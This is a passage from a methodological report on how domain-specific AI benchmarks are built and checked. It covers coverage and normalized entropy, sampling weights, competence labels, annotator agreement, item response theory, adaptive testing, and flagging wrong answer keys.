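| O*NET work activities | 26 of 41 | 63% |
| Subdomains in Agents' Last Exam | 16 of 55 | 29% |
| O*NET tasks | 208 of 1,470 | 14% |

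The O*NET rows come from Patwardhan and colleagues and describe the public subset. The other row comes from Sun and colleagues, who used a language model to help map earlier benchmarks onto their own taxonomy. Their benchmark covers all 55 subdomains because they built it to do so. The comparison is more informative about the 16 other major benchmarks, which together leave 13 subdomains uncovered.

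Broad categories are easier to cover than narrow ones. Patel and colleagues map their business questions to 24 O*NET work activities, nearly as many as GDPval's public subset, even though all their questions come from teaching cases. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds a similar pattern across many benchmarks for AI agents. It places each benchmark example in a hierarchy of work domains and another of skills, then calculates the share of branches covered in each. Together, the benchmarks cover 85.4% of the skills but only 56.5% of the domains. A single task can involve several general skills, such as getting information and analysing data, but belong to only one narrow occupation.

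Counting categories also gives a subfield with one item the same weight as a subfield with a hundred. Islam and colleagues address this with normalized entropy, which measures how evenly the items are spread across subfields. If a field has N subfields and pₖ is the share of items in subfield k, the entropy is H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, and the normalized version is H/log N. It equals 0 when all the items are in one subfield and 1 when every subfield has the same number.

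Suppose 140 of the 200 questions in the invented grid-protection benchmark concern relay settings (70%), and fault diagnosis, equipment testing and communications have 20 each (10%). Using natural logarithms, H = 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.940. Dividing H by log 4 (1.386) gives 0.68. If each subfield had 50 questions, the result would be 1.

By this measure, FLAME's benchmarks are spread very evenly over their textbook chapters. They score 0.98 for machine learning, 0.997 for corporate finance and 0.96 for personal finance. Existing benchmarks score between 0.60 and 0.84 on the same lists of competencies. The lowest machine learning score, 0.68, is for the relevant part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. That part has only 21 questions, which can cover at most 21 competencies, so even a perfect spread would score below 1 if the list is longer.

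Normalized entropy also depends on how the categories are divided. If the grid benchmark's makers split relay settings into seven topics with 20 questions each, they would have ten equal categories, and the score would rise from 0.68 to 1 with the same questions. Textbook chapters have the same weakness, since an author may give a topic three chapters for teaching reasons.

A more basic problem is that an even spread, which is what entropy measures, represents a field only if the field's own work is evenly spread. If grid engineers really spend 70% of their time on relay settings, the uneven benchmark is the one that matches their work. Judging representativeness therefore also requires an estimate of the field's own proportions. For BankerToolBench, Lau and colleagues surveyed a stratified sample of 322 investment bankers and based the distribution of their 100 tasks on the results. The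 benchmark has 37, 30, 27, 3, 2 and 1 tasks across six types of work, for a normalized entropy of about 0.73. FLAME's benchmarks score far higher, but BankerToolBench has better evidence that its proportions match what people in the field do.

All these measures start from a list of categories that may not include what a particular user needs. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) starts from the user's request instead. Its search tool turns a description such as "write a function in Go" into sample questions and looks for similar items among 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites. A language model then filters out irrelevant results. To test coverage, the researchers changed one detail of a request at a time and compared the share of retrieved items that were relevant. For requests to write a function, the share was 87% for Python, 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for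 Go. A high "programming" score on these suites could therefore be a poor measure of a model's ability in Go.

The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model judged relevance. In a separate check on requests that matched existing test sets, the model gave the retrieved items an average relevance of 0.88 out of 1, while human annotators gave them 0.58. The annotators also often disagreed with one another. However, a simple keyword search showed the same trends, so the gap between Python and Go probably reflects what is in the benchmarks. The tool also finds only the gaps that someone thinks to look for.

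### Even or proportional sampling

Designers have good reason not to copy a field's proportions exactly, because rare tasks would get too few items to score. In BankerToolBench, 10 of the 26 subcategories have only one task each. One of these concerns covenant headroom, or how close a borrower is to breaking the terms of a loan. A single task cannot show whether a model can assess this reliably, which a banker would want to know.

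Solving this by making the benchmark bigger would take a lot of expert time. A subcategory needs about 25 right-or-wrong items to keep the standard error of its score to 10 percentage points at most. If the subcategory is 1% of the field, a proportional benchmark would need 2,500 items in total. Bankers took an average of five hours to complete each BankerToolBench task, so 2,500 such tasks would take them about 12,500 hours.

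Sampling more evenly gives the rare subfields enough items but reduces precision elsewhere. The next table shows the largest possible standard errors, in percentage points, for the 200 grid questions. It assumes that relay settings are 70% of the work and the other three subfields are 10% each, and that the overall score uses these weights.

| Score | Proportional (140, 20, 20, 20) | Even (50, 50, 50, 50) |
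|---|---|---|
| Relay settings | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Each smaller subfield | 11.2 | 7.1 |
| Overall | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Proportional sampling is better for estimating how well a model would do on the work as a whole, while even sampling is better for finding out whether it fails in a particular subfield, such as fault diagnosis. The designers' argument for even sampling therefore justifies reporting subfield scores, but not reporting a plain average of all the items as the model's score for the field. A designer can still calculate a representative total from an even sample by weighting each subfield's score by its share of the field's work.

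The choice of weights can noticeably change a benchmark's results. On FrontierMat, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 47.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.3%. The benchmark's problems fall into four groups by physical scale, and groups with more problems count for more in these totals. If the groups counted equally, the scores would be 42.2% and 42.9%. Both are more than four points lower, though the difference between the models is too small to mean much either way.

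Good weights require data that few benchmark makers have collected. GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, however many people work in it, so its plain average does not reflect the occupations' shares of employment or wages. The government figures used to select the occupations could supply those weights. Within an occupation, tasks could be weighted by O*NET's ratings of their frequency and importance. These ratings can conflict. For example, shutting down a failing grid is rare but critical. Failing at that task would barely lower a model's total score if tasks were weighted by frequency, so designers who care about it need to write enough items to score it separately.

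## Annotation studies: labelling the competence each question needs

A score for fault diagnosis, or for "reasoning", averages only the items with that label. If the labels are wrong, the score measures some other mix of abilities, even if the items as a whole represent the field well. Some benchmark makers assign labels by answer format, and some write each item to fit a label chosen in advance. Others use people or a language model to label finished items. Most of the labels discussed below name an ability, but a label can also name a topic or, as in FrontierMat, a physical scale.

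### Answer format as the label: NuclearQAv2

*NuclearQAv2* has the simplest scheme, with one answer format for each competence:

| Format | Items | Intended competence | Sample item, paraphrased | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 750 | Factual knowledge | True or false: alpha and beta decay both have continuous energy spectra | False |
| Numeric | 206 | Quantitative reasoning | How many kilograms of natural uranium does it take to make enriched fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235? | 200 |
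| Verbal | 283 | Conceptual understanding | What do you call nuclei with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons? | Isotopes |

The labels fit these samples poorly. The answer to the verbal item is a word that many people learn at school. A model can supply it by matching a definition to a term, even if it cannot explain why two isotopes of uranium behave differently in a reactor. Under most other schemes, this item would count as recall.

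A model could arguably make more use of understanding on the yes/no item. In alpha decay, the particles are emitted with fixed energies. In beta decay, the electron shares the released energy with a second particle, so its own energy can take any value up to a maximum. A model could work this out or simply recall it, and the answer "false" doesn't show which it did.

An engineer would normally answer the numeric item with a mass balance, F = P(p − w)/(f − w). Here F is the mass of natural uranium, P is the mass of enriched fuel, and f, p and w are the percentages of uranium-235 in the natural uranium, the fuel and the leftover waste. The question gives neither p nor w. Natural uranium is about 0.711% uranium-235. If the fuel is enriched to 4%, making 25 kg of it takes about 186 kg of natural uranium if the waste retains 0.2% uranium-235, or 225 kg if it retains 0.3%. The benchmark accepts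 any answer within 15% of the key (170 to 230 kg), so both would pass. A model that recalled "about 200" from a textbook would also pass, and because the prompt asks for the number without any reasoning, a marker couldn't tell whether the model had calculated it.

The results also fit poorly with the labels. The paper concludes that most of the nine models did best on the yes/no items, but in its results only three did. The other six did best on the verbal items, one of them by a negligible margin. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 82.3% on verbal items, 80.2% on yes/no items and 66.5% on numeric items. According to the labels, this would mean that GPT-5.2 is slightly better at understanding the concepts of nuclear engineering than at knowing the facts. If the isotopes question is typical, a likelier explanation is that many verbal items only require the model to supply a term.

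The formats also differ in who wrote the questions, which could partly explain a gap between them. The numeric items come from exercises in the textbook, while Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, wrote the verbal items and some of the yes/no ones. The formatting rules may matter as well. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 38.3% on the yes/no items, which is worse than guessing would do on a balanced set, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the score. The instructions require the answer inside a typesetting command, and a model that left the command out would probably lose the mark. For numeric items, the published settings end the output at the first full stop, which would turn 0.35 into 0 unless something else in the software prevented it.

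### Writing items to fit a label: Bloom's taxonomy

Other schemes sort questions by the kind of thinking they call for. LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, separates recalling a rule from applying it. For example, stating the rule against hearsay would be recall, while deciding whether a particular statement is hearsay would be applying the rule. SciKnowEval sorts science questions into levels, from remembering knowledge to using it.

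Many such schemes resemble Bloom's taxonomy, which educators introduced in 1956 to classify learning goals, from recalling facts to higher-order skills such as analysis. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, used it to build benchmarks for teaching, dietetics and caregiving, where there are few exam questions to reuse. A language model extracted recommended practices from professional guidance, such as a book on teaching methods and the US dietary guidelines, and experts checked these practices. GPT-4o mini then wrote short scenarios in which someone fails to follow one of the practices, but the scenarios do not name the practice.

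Each scenario became four multiple-choice items, one for each of four Bloom levels. The correct practice stays the same, but the question and the wording of the options change. One of the teaching practices is "retrieval practice", which means having students recall material from memory:

| Level | Question | How the option describes retrieval practice |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Which practice did the person violate? | It strengthens long-term memory |
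| Understand | Which practice best explains the problem? | Without it, students soon forgot the key concepts |
| Apply | Which practice should the person use next time? | Start the class with a short recall quiz |
| Analyse | Which practice fits the scenario best, compared with the others? | It improves retention but may mean more grading |

The scheme stops at "analyse" because Chen, Le and colleagues consider multiple-choice questions unsuitable for Bloom's two highest levels, "evaluate" and "create".

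If the levels described increasing demands on models, accuracy should fall from "remember" to "analyse". It did not do so consistently. These are the averages for the eight models in the main comparison:

| Level | Teaching | Diet | Caregiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 62.0% | 67.0% | 67.4% |
| Understand | 56.0% | 56.3% | 73.1% |
| Apply | 48.5% | 62.0% | 71.6% |
| Analyse | 74.1% | 58.5% | 81.0% |

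In caregiving, all eight models did better on "analyse" than on "remember". Seven did in teaching, though one of them was close to random guessing on both. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 69.9% on "remember" and 90.4% on "analyse". In diet, seven of the eight did better on "remember".

Chen, Le and colleagues read this as a difference between models and human learners, for whom the higher levels of the taxonomy are supposed to be more complex. That may be right, but the way they made the items suggests a simpler explanation. To answer a "remember" item, the model has to read a story and infer which practice is missing, which is not really recall. An "analyse" item requires much the same inference, but its options spell out the benefits and costs of each practice. If the story describes students forgetting last week's material, an option that mentions better retention is a strong clue. The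 models may have done better on the "analyse" items because the options helped them more, not because they are better at analysis than at memory.

Keeping the scenario fixed is a strength of this design because it rules out the possibility that the "analyse" items happened to cover easier topics. But neither the fixed scenario nor the expert review can show whether the new wording changed the competence required. Three experts rated 50 scenarios from each field on whether they were realistic, showed exactly one violation and avoided giving away the answer. They found 96% acceptable, but they did not rate the Bloom levels.

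### Measuring agreement: Cohen's kappa

The usual way to check labels is to have two people label the same items independently and see how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two annotators who both label most items "recall" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement, and pₑ is the proportion expected if each annotator kept their own overall rate of using each label but assigned the labels at random. Suppose that two engineers label 100 of the invented grid questions:

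| | Second engineer: recall | Second engineer: reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer: recall | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| First engineer: reasoning | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 75 items, so pₒ = 0.75. The first engineer uses "recall" 65% of the time and the second 60%, so by chance they would both choose it on 0.65 × 0.60 = 39% of items. They would both choose "reasoning" on 0.35 × 0.40 = 14%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.53, and κ = (0.75 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53) = 0.47. In other words, the engineers achieved a little under half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. (The Brennan–Prediger kappa from Bean and colleagues' survey would be 0.50 here.)

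A low kappa shows that at least one annotator is applying the labels unreliably, or that the definitions are too vague. A high kappa shows only that annotators apply a rule consistently, and the rule may have little to do with the competence it names. Any two people who labelled the *NuclearQAv2* items by its rule would look at the answer format and agree every time, for a kappa of 1, but the isotopes question would still test recall.

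### Asking practitioners: L2-Bench

Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tried to base the labels in *L2-Bench* on professional practice and then test them with many practitioners. The benchmark, which comes mainly from Oxford University Press, has 1,000 tasks in designing lessons and materials for people learning English as a second language. It divides this work into 12 broad competences, such as lesson planning, giving feedback and evaluating performance, and 31 narrower ones. The team derived these from five widely used frameworks for language teaching, including the Common European Framework of Reference. People and language models then wrote tasks for each competence, varying details such as the learners' age, English level and classroom resources.

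The validation study had 221 participants from 45 countries, including teachers, assessment specialists, academics and some learners. They gave 1,447 ratings on 474 tasks, after the team excluded 20 raters whose answers looked careless or dishonest. They rated two qualities out of 5:

| Quality | Target | Average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity of the task | 4.0 | 4.42 | 4.38 to 4.46 |
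| Adequacy of the scoring criteria | 3.5 | 4.18 | 4.14 to 4.22 |

Both averages met or exceeded their targets for each of the 12 competences. Edgell and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the competences are coherent. It is good evidence that the tasks resemble real work and that the criteria suit them. It supports the labels less directly, because a task can be authentic and well scored but still depend on a different competence from the one in its label. A feedback task, for instance, might depend mainly on spotting a grammatical error. A more direct test would be to hide the labels and ask practitioners which of the 12 competences each task needs.

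The team trusts the results for whole competences more than those for single tasks, partly because each task received only about three ratings on average. Raters also differed consistently in how strict they were, and these differences accounted for 27% to 33% of the variation in ratings. A task that happened to get three lenient raters would therefore be rated too highly.

The published confidence interval implies that individual ratings of authenticity had a standard deviation of about 0.8. The average for a task with three ratings therefore has a standard error of 0.8/√3, or nearly half a point, which is larger than the gap between the overall average rating and the target. A competence has about 120 ratings, so the standard error of its average is only about 0.07, or somewhat higher because each person rated several tasks. Competence averages are therefore far more precise than task averages,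 but they can hide individual bad tasks, so the study gives little assurance about any particular label.

Practitioners also judged whether model answers met individual scoring criteria. Their raw agreement was 89.8%, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.362. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it can also handle many raters and missing ratings. The two figures imply that chance agreement was about 84%, as expected if around 91% of all verdicts were "pass". Edgell and colleagues take the high raw agreement as a sign that practitioners share an idea of competent work, but much of it could have arisen because most criteria were easy to meet. Their argument that some disagreement is natural in teaching, where good practitioners follow different approaches, is more convincing.

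The team's automated marker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the human raters' majority verdict at a kappa of 0.746. The paper rightly warns against comparing this with the alpha of 0.362, because taking a majority verdict removes some of the differences between raters.

### Graded demands: ADeLe

A single label can't describe an item that needs several abilities, so Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, score each item on 18 demands. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The other two are how unusual the item is and how long it takes to complete, which make it harder without requiring more ability. Their collection, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks.

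Each demand runs from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). In a classic psychology puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about what follows from statements such as "all A are B" and "no C are D" might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds.

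The method has four steps:

1. The researchers write a rubric for each demand, which describes every level and gives three example items for it.
2. GPT-4o reads one rubric and one item, reasons about them and returns a whole number from 0 to 5. Repeating this for every demand and item produced 289,944 scores.
3. Each model under test answers all the items. The researchers plot its success rate against the level of each demand, leaving out items on which some other demand is higher. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.
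4. For each model, a statistical predictor learns which items the model gets right. Its inputs are the 18 demand scores and a further number for how hard the answer is to guess.

To check GPT-4o's scores, five people scored 900 of these item–demand pairs, 50 for each demand, with three people scoring each pair. When their scores differed by two levels or more, they met to agree on a score, and a majority vote settled smaller differences. All five were on the research team, so the check shows that people who know the rubrics well can apply them, but not that outsiders would reach the same scores.

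The agreement statistic was r_WG, which equals 1 minus the ratio of the ratings' variance to the variance expected from raters who choose levels at random. It averaged 0.83 among the people before their discussions and 0.86 between their final scores and GPT-4o's. These values are well above 0.7, a common threshold for good agreement, but they allow a fair amount of imprecision. With six levels, random ratings have a variance of 35/12, or 2.92. Two raters who always differed by one level would have a variance of 0.5 and so an r_WG of 1 − 0.5/2.92 = 0.83. One level is a big step on these scales, because the researchers intend items at each level to be solvable by roughly a tenth as many people as items at the level below.

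Agreement between the human annotators and GPT-4o was lowest (0.75) for knowledge of applied sciences, which includes medicine, law and engineering. Agreement among the annotators themselves was second lowest for this demand (0.73). Specialised benchmarks often come from these fields. The annotators noted that some items were beyond their expertise, so a similar check for a domain benchmark would need annotators from the field.

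Judged by these scores, existing benchmarks often seem less specific than their descriptions suggest. One set of civil service exam questions is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that it also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities, so a low score could have several causes.

### Predicting success on new items

Prediction is a tougher test of labels than agreement. If the scores reflect what models need, they should help forecast which new items a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 15 models, all now old. They measured the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

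The supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) adds tests that use only some of the scores. All figures below are averages that give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Information used for the forecast | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
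| All 19 ADeLe numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The 16 abilities and areas of knowledge | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The item's full text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

On items from familiar tasks, forecasts from the 19 numeric labels are as accurate as those from a language model trained on the full text, and they lose less accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks. The labels are also far more useful than Bloom's levels. When GPT-4o labelled the same items by Bloom level, forecasts for familiar tasks reached only 0.66. That comparison slightly favours the labels, because it uses 19 numbers per item against one, but forecasts from GPT-4o's single rating of each item's difficulty still reached 0.73.

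These results show that the labels, taken together, help predict where models fail, including on benchmarks not used to train the predictor, but not that each label measures what its name suggests. Three numbers that describe no competence already give a forecast of 0.74, so some of the predictability comes from the way questions are built. The competence scores also tend to rise together, so a high score for logical reasoning may partly indicate that the item is hard in general. Human difficulty ratings raise a similar problem.

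The forecasts may be less accurate for today's models. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, already answered 84% of the items correctly, and forecasts of its results on new benchmarks reached only 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this drop to having too few very hard items, and newer models would provide even fewer failures to learn from.

### What a person needs and what a model needs

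Annotators usually label an item by imagining how a person would solve it, but a model may solve it differently. A student who has never seen the uranium question has to set up the mass balance, which takes quantitative reasoning. A model may have seen that exercise, or many like it, during training, so the item may test its memory instead. ADeLe's unusualness score is meant to allow for this. It is based on GPT-4o's estimate of how likely an item is to appear online or in textbooks, not on a search of any model's training data.

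The same label may also matter more for some models than others. Zhou and colleagues ranked the ADeLe numbers by how much each contributed to the forecasts for three families of models. Logical reasoning came second for Meta's Llama models but was not in the top ten for a family of small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Such rankings are unstable when the inputs overlap, so this result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a competence label depends on the solver as well as the item.

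Sometimes a task tests only part of the competence it is labelled with. One competence in L2-Bench is acting as a partner in conversation, but every task in the benchmark calls for only a single reply. Conversation also involves remembering what a learner said earlier and adjusting to their mistakes. GPT 5.4 ranks second overall but does worse on this competence than three lower-ranked models, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Haiku 4.5. Edgell and colleagues acknowledge that they need longer exchanges to find out whether weaknesses of this kind are real.

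A single label can mislead when an item needs several competences. MedCalcBench, one of the benchmarks in ADeLe, asks models to make medical calculations, which require them to know the right formula, find the relevant patient details and do the arithmetic. If an item is labelled only "medical knowledge", an arithmetic error lowers the medical knowledge score. Separate demand scores make it possible to look for the ability that falls furthest short of an item's demands. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, likely because its second ability is 2 and the item demands 4.

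A model can also fail an item for reasons other than a lack of competence. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses similar rubrics to label the tendencies that help or hurt a model on an item. One item offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but a model that can easily calculate this may still choose wrongly because it is too cautious or too reckless. The label therefore sets both a lower and an upper limit on the tendency, whereas a competence label needs no upper limit because more ability never hurts.

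Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that tendencies and capabilities together predicted success better than either alone. They built easy items to expose tendencies, so the result doesn't show how often tendencies cause failures in ordinary domain benchmarks. Such failures seem most likely on items that require a judgement about risk. In the grid benchmark, for example, a question might ask whether to reconnect a line when the records of the fault are incomplete. A model that always recommended waiting for more data would fail some of these questions, and if they were labelled "fault diagnosis", evaluators could mistake its caution for a lack of engineering knowledge.

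## Statistical estimates of difficulty from model answers

One way to sort items into difficulty levels that takes little effort is to run several models on every item and count how many fail. But the failure rate depends on the models as well as the item. Suppose a question in the grid-protection benchmark is labeled hard if at least 60% of models get it wrong. A question that 73% of small models and 50% of larger ones fail would be labeled hard if only the small models were tested, and medium if only the larger ones were.

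Item response theory (IRT) addresses this problem by estimating item difficulty and model ability together. Educational testers use it, for example, to compare students who sat different versions of an exam.

### From one parameter to four

The simplest version gives each item one parameter, its difficulty b. A model of ability θ answers correctly with probability

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

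When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 0.5. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. If the frontier model A has an ability of 1 and the cheaper model B an ability of 0, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Difficulty of the item | Model A (ability 1) | Model B (ability 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

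The question in the opening example belongs in the middle row. Its difficulty is 1 for both kinds of model, although models like A fail it 50% of the time and models like B fail it 73% of the time. A's ability is one unit higher than B's for all three items, but A leads by 15 percentage points on the first, 23 on the second and 7 on the third. The gap between two models' scores therefore also depends on the spread of difficulty within a benchmark.

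The two-parameter version adds discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the probability rises with ability: P = σ(a(θ − b)). On an item of difficulty 1, A's chance is still 0.50 for any a. B's chance is 0.12 if a = 2 and 0.38 if a = 0.5, so an item with the higher discrimination separates the two models much better.

A third parameter, c, sets a lower limit on the success rate, mainly to allow for guessing: P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)). With four answer options, c is around 0.25, which raises A's chance on the item of difficulty 3 from 0.12 to 0.34. Fitting the one-parameter formula to that 34% success rate would give a difficulty of 1.7 instead of 3.

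The four-parameter version adds an upper limit, d, on the success rate of even the strongest models: P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)). Psychologists introduced it to allow for careless mistakes by able people. On benchmarks, it helps identify questions with wrong answer keys.

### What fitting requires

Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so the fitting software adjusts its estimates of both until it can no longer make the actual table of answers more probable. The resulting scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged. Researchers usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A difficulty of 1 is then one standard deviation above the average ability of the models in that study, so the same number can mean something different in another study.

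Estimating difficulty requires varied models, because an item that every model passes could be arbitrarily easy, and one that every model fails could be arbitrarily hard. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) tested 114 models from 2023 to 2026 on 20,986 items and had to drop 1,685 of the items (8%) because every text-generating model gave the same answer. It also excluded models whose patterns of right and wrong answers were too similar to another model's, since near-copies add little information. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analysed 1,000 openly available models from a public leaderboard, but only 869 were distinct, and they covered only 50 combinations of base family and size.

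Each item also needs answers from enough models. In the one-parameter version with known abilities, the standard error of an item's difficulty is about 1/√(ΣP(1 − P)), where P is a model's chance of answering correctly and the sum runs over the models that answered the item. With 100 models, the standard error is 0.2 if each has a 50% chance and 0.46 if each has a 5% chance, so difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest items.

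Published data are often much thinner than this. Stanford AIMS Lab's public table of results for Humanity's Last Exam covers 19 models and 1,792 items, but only 39% of the cells contain a result, or about seven answers per item. The standard error of a difficulty estimated from seven answers is at least 0.7, which is most of the distance between models A and B.

The computation can fail even with plenty of data. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter version to results from 2,211 models. A standard statistics package could not reach a solution for four of the six benchmarks. Their own method handled all six, and the item features it recovered agreed with human annotations.

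The estimated difficulties still need checking, because the software will produce them even if the formula describes the data badly. One check is to hide some answers and predict them. Land and Bikel's predictions did well, except on groups of items with many wrong answer keys. Another check is to estimate difficulties from separate groups of models and compare the results. Paquin and Jain split their 1,000 models at random into two halves, and the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. This shows that the estimates are very precise for models like those on the leaderboard, but it doesn't show whether they hold for other kinds of model, because both halves came from the same population.

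A third check measures how far the observed patterns of answers depart from the predicted ones. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) use RMSEA, a statistic for which values below 0.08 are conventionally acceptable. Their five benchmarks scored between 0.04 and 0.07, while an earlier shortened version of one of them scored 0.14. They found that earlier projects that used IRT to shorten benchmarks had not reported fit.

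### New items and adaptive tests

To add items to an existing scale, benchmark makers have models whose abilities they have already estimated answer the new items, then find the difficulty for each item that best explains the results. To estimate the difficulty of each of 40 new grid questions with a standard error of 0.2, they would need at least 100 models of suitable ability to answer every question, or 4,000 answers in total. Companies also withdraw old models, so the makers may need to find others that can connect the new items to the old scale.

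Estimating difficulty from a question's text is a poor substitute for testing models on the question. Paquin and Jain tried to predict difficulty from the text of items in MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Nine measures of language and logical structure explained about 3% of the variation in difficulty. A text-encoding model applied to the question and answer options, combined with the item's subject, explained 16%.

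Once the items are on a scale, testing a further model is much cheaper, because the evaluator can skip items that it will almost certainly pass or fail. In the one-parameter version, an item's information about a model's ability is P(1 − P). For model A, this is 0.25 on an item of difficulty 1 but only 0.105 on an item of difficulty −1 or 3, so it takes about 2.4 of those to replace one well-matched item. ATLAS, the system that Li and colleagues built, works like a computerised exam that adapts to the candidate:

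1. It assumes that the model's ability is 0 and gives it the item with the closest difficulty.
2. It updates the ability estimate after each answer.
3. It picks the next item at random from the five that are most informative at the estimated ability.
4. It stops when the standard error falls to a target, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500.

On HellaSwag, which tests everyday inference, ATLAS used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the full set by an average of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for estimates based on 100 random items. The target standard error was 0.1, which should produce an average difference of about 0.08. The actual difference was roughly twice that, so ATLAS seems to overestimate its precision.

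Ability estimates can also separate models with the same score. Two models both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but ATLAS estimated their abilities at 1.2 and 0.6. Li and colleagues explain that the first model did better on the harder items. This raised its estimate because the harder items on this benchmark also discriminated better, and the fuller formula gives such items more weight. Difficulty alone would not separate the two models, since the one-parameter version always gives equal ability estimates to models with equal scores on the same items.

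Adaptive testing is less suited to domain benchmarks. ATLAS relies on full sets of answers from more than 3,000 models, which the makers of a nuclear engineering benchmark are unlikely to have. Choosing the most informative items can also undo work on coverage. If questions about fault diagnosis do little to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, an adaptive test on power grids might include hardly any of them. Li and colleagues recommend rules to keep the content balanced.

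### Wrong keys that look like difficult questions

IRT assumes the answer key is correct. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, which raises the item's estimated difficulty. Paquin and Jain could measure this effect because other researchers had rechecked 5,984 MMLU items and flagged 374 (6.25%) as faulty. The flagged items had an average difficulty of +1.86, against −0.10 for the others. Under the one-parameter formula, a model of average ability would have a 13% chance of answering an item correctly at a difficulty of +1.86 and a 52% chance at −0.10. Sorting MMLU by estimated difficulty would therefore put a disproportionate share of the wrong keys in the "hard" group.

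However, a low success rate does not prove that an answer key is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models on statistics exams, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both in a high school exam. One question asked for the names of three sampling methods in order, and the key had swapped the first two. The other rechecked questions had correct keys. Some were difficult, some needed an image, and some referred to an earlier question that the model had not seen.

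Land and Bikel consider which models fail an item, which is more informative than how many fail. Stronger models do better than weaker ones on a difficult item with a sound key, but often do worse on an item with a wrong key, because they are more likely to give the right answer and have it marked wrong. The two-parameter version normally requires success to rise with ability, so it can only treat the second pattern as high difficulty or low discrimination. Land and Bikel instead fit each item twice with the four-parameter formula, once with the upper limit d fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, which makes success fall towards zero as ability rises. They flag an item if the falling curve fits the answers better.

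They applied this method to seven benchmarks. Three contain factual questions in science and mathematics. The other four are "preference" benchmarks, in which a model picks the best of two or more responses and the key records the benchmark makers' choice. The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it could fit. According to the reference labels, 81% of the flagged items had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had wrong keys.

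These figures depend on GPT-5.4, which produced the reference labels by weighing other models' judgements. Strong models therefore both flagged the suspect items and did most of the checking. Land and Bikel's review of the top items confirmed many of the errors but also found that GPT-5.4 sometimes supported the answer key when the question had no clear answer. They recommend treating flagged items as candidates for human review, since a sound question can also be flagged if strong models all choose the same tempting wrong option.

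Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key gave 91.5% precision in the top 200, nearly as good as the full method, without fitting any curves. Counting disagreement among all the models gave only 73.5%. With the full panel of models, 98% of the top 100 flagged items had wrong keys, compared with 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven.

Some of the errors came from mechanical rules for producing answer keys, some from questions the makers had copied from older benchmarks without checking, and some from questions with several acceptable answers. In one geometry item, both responses correctly gave the angle as 37°, but the key accepted only one of them.

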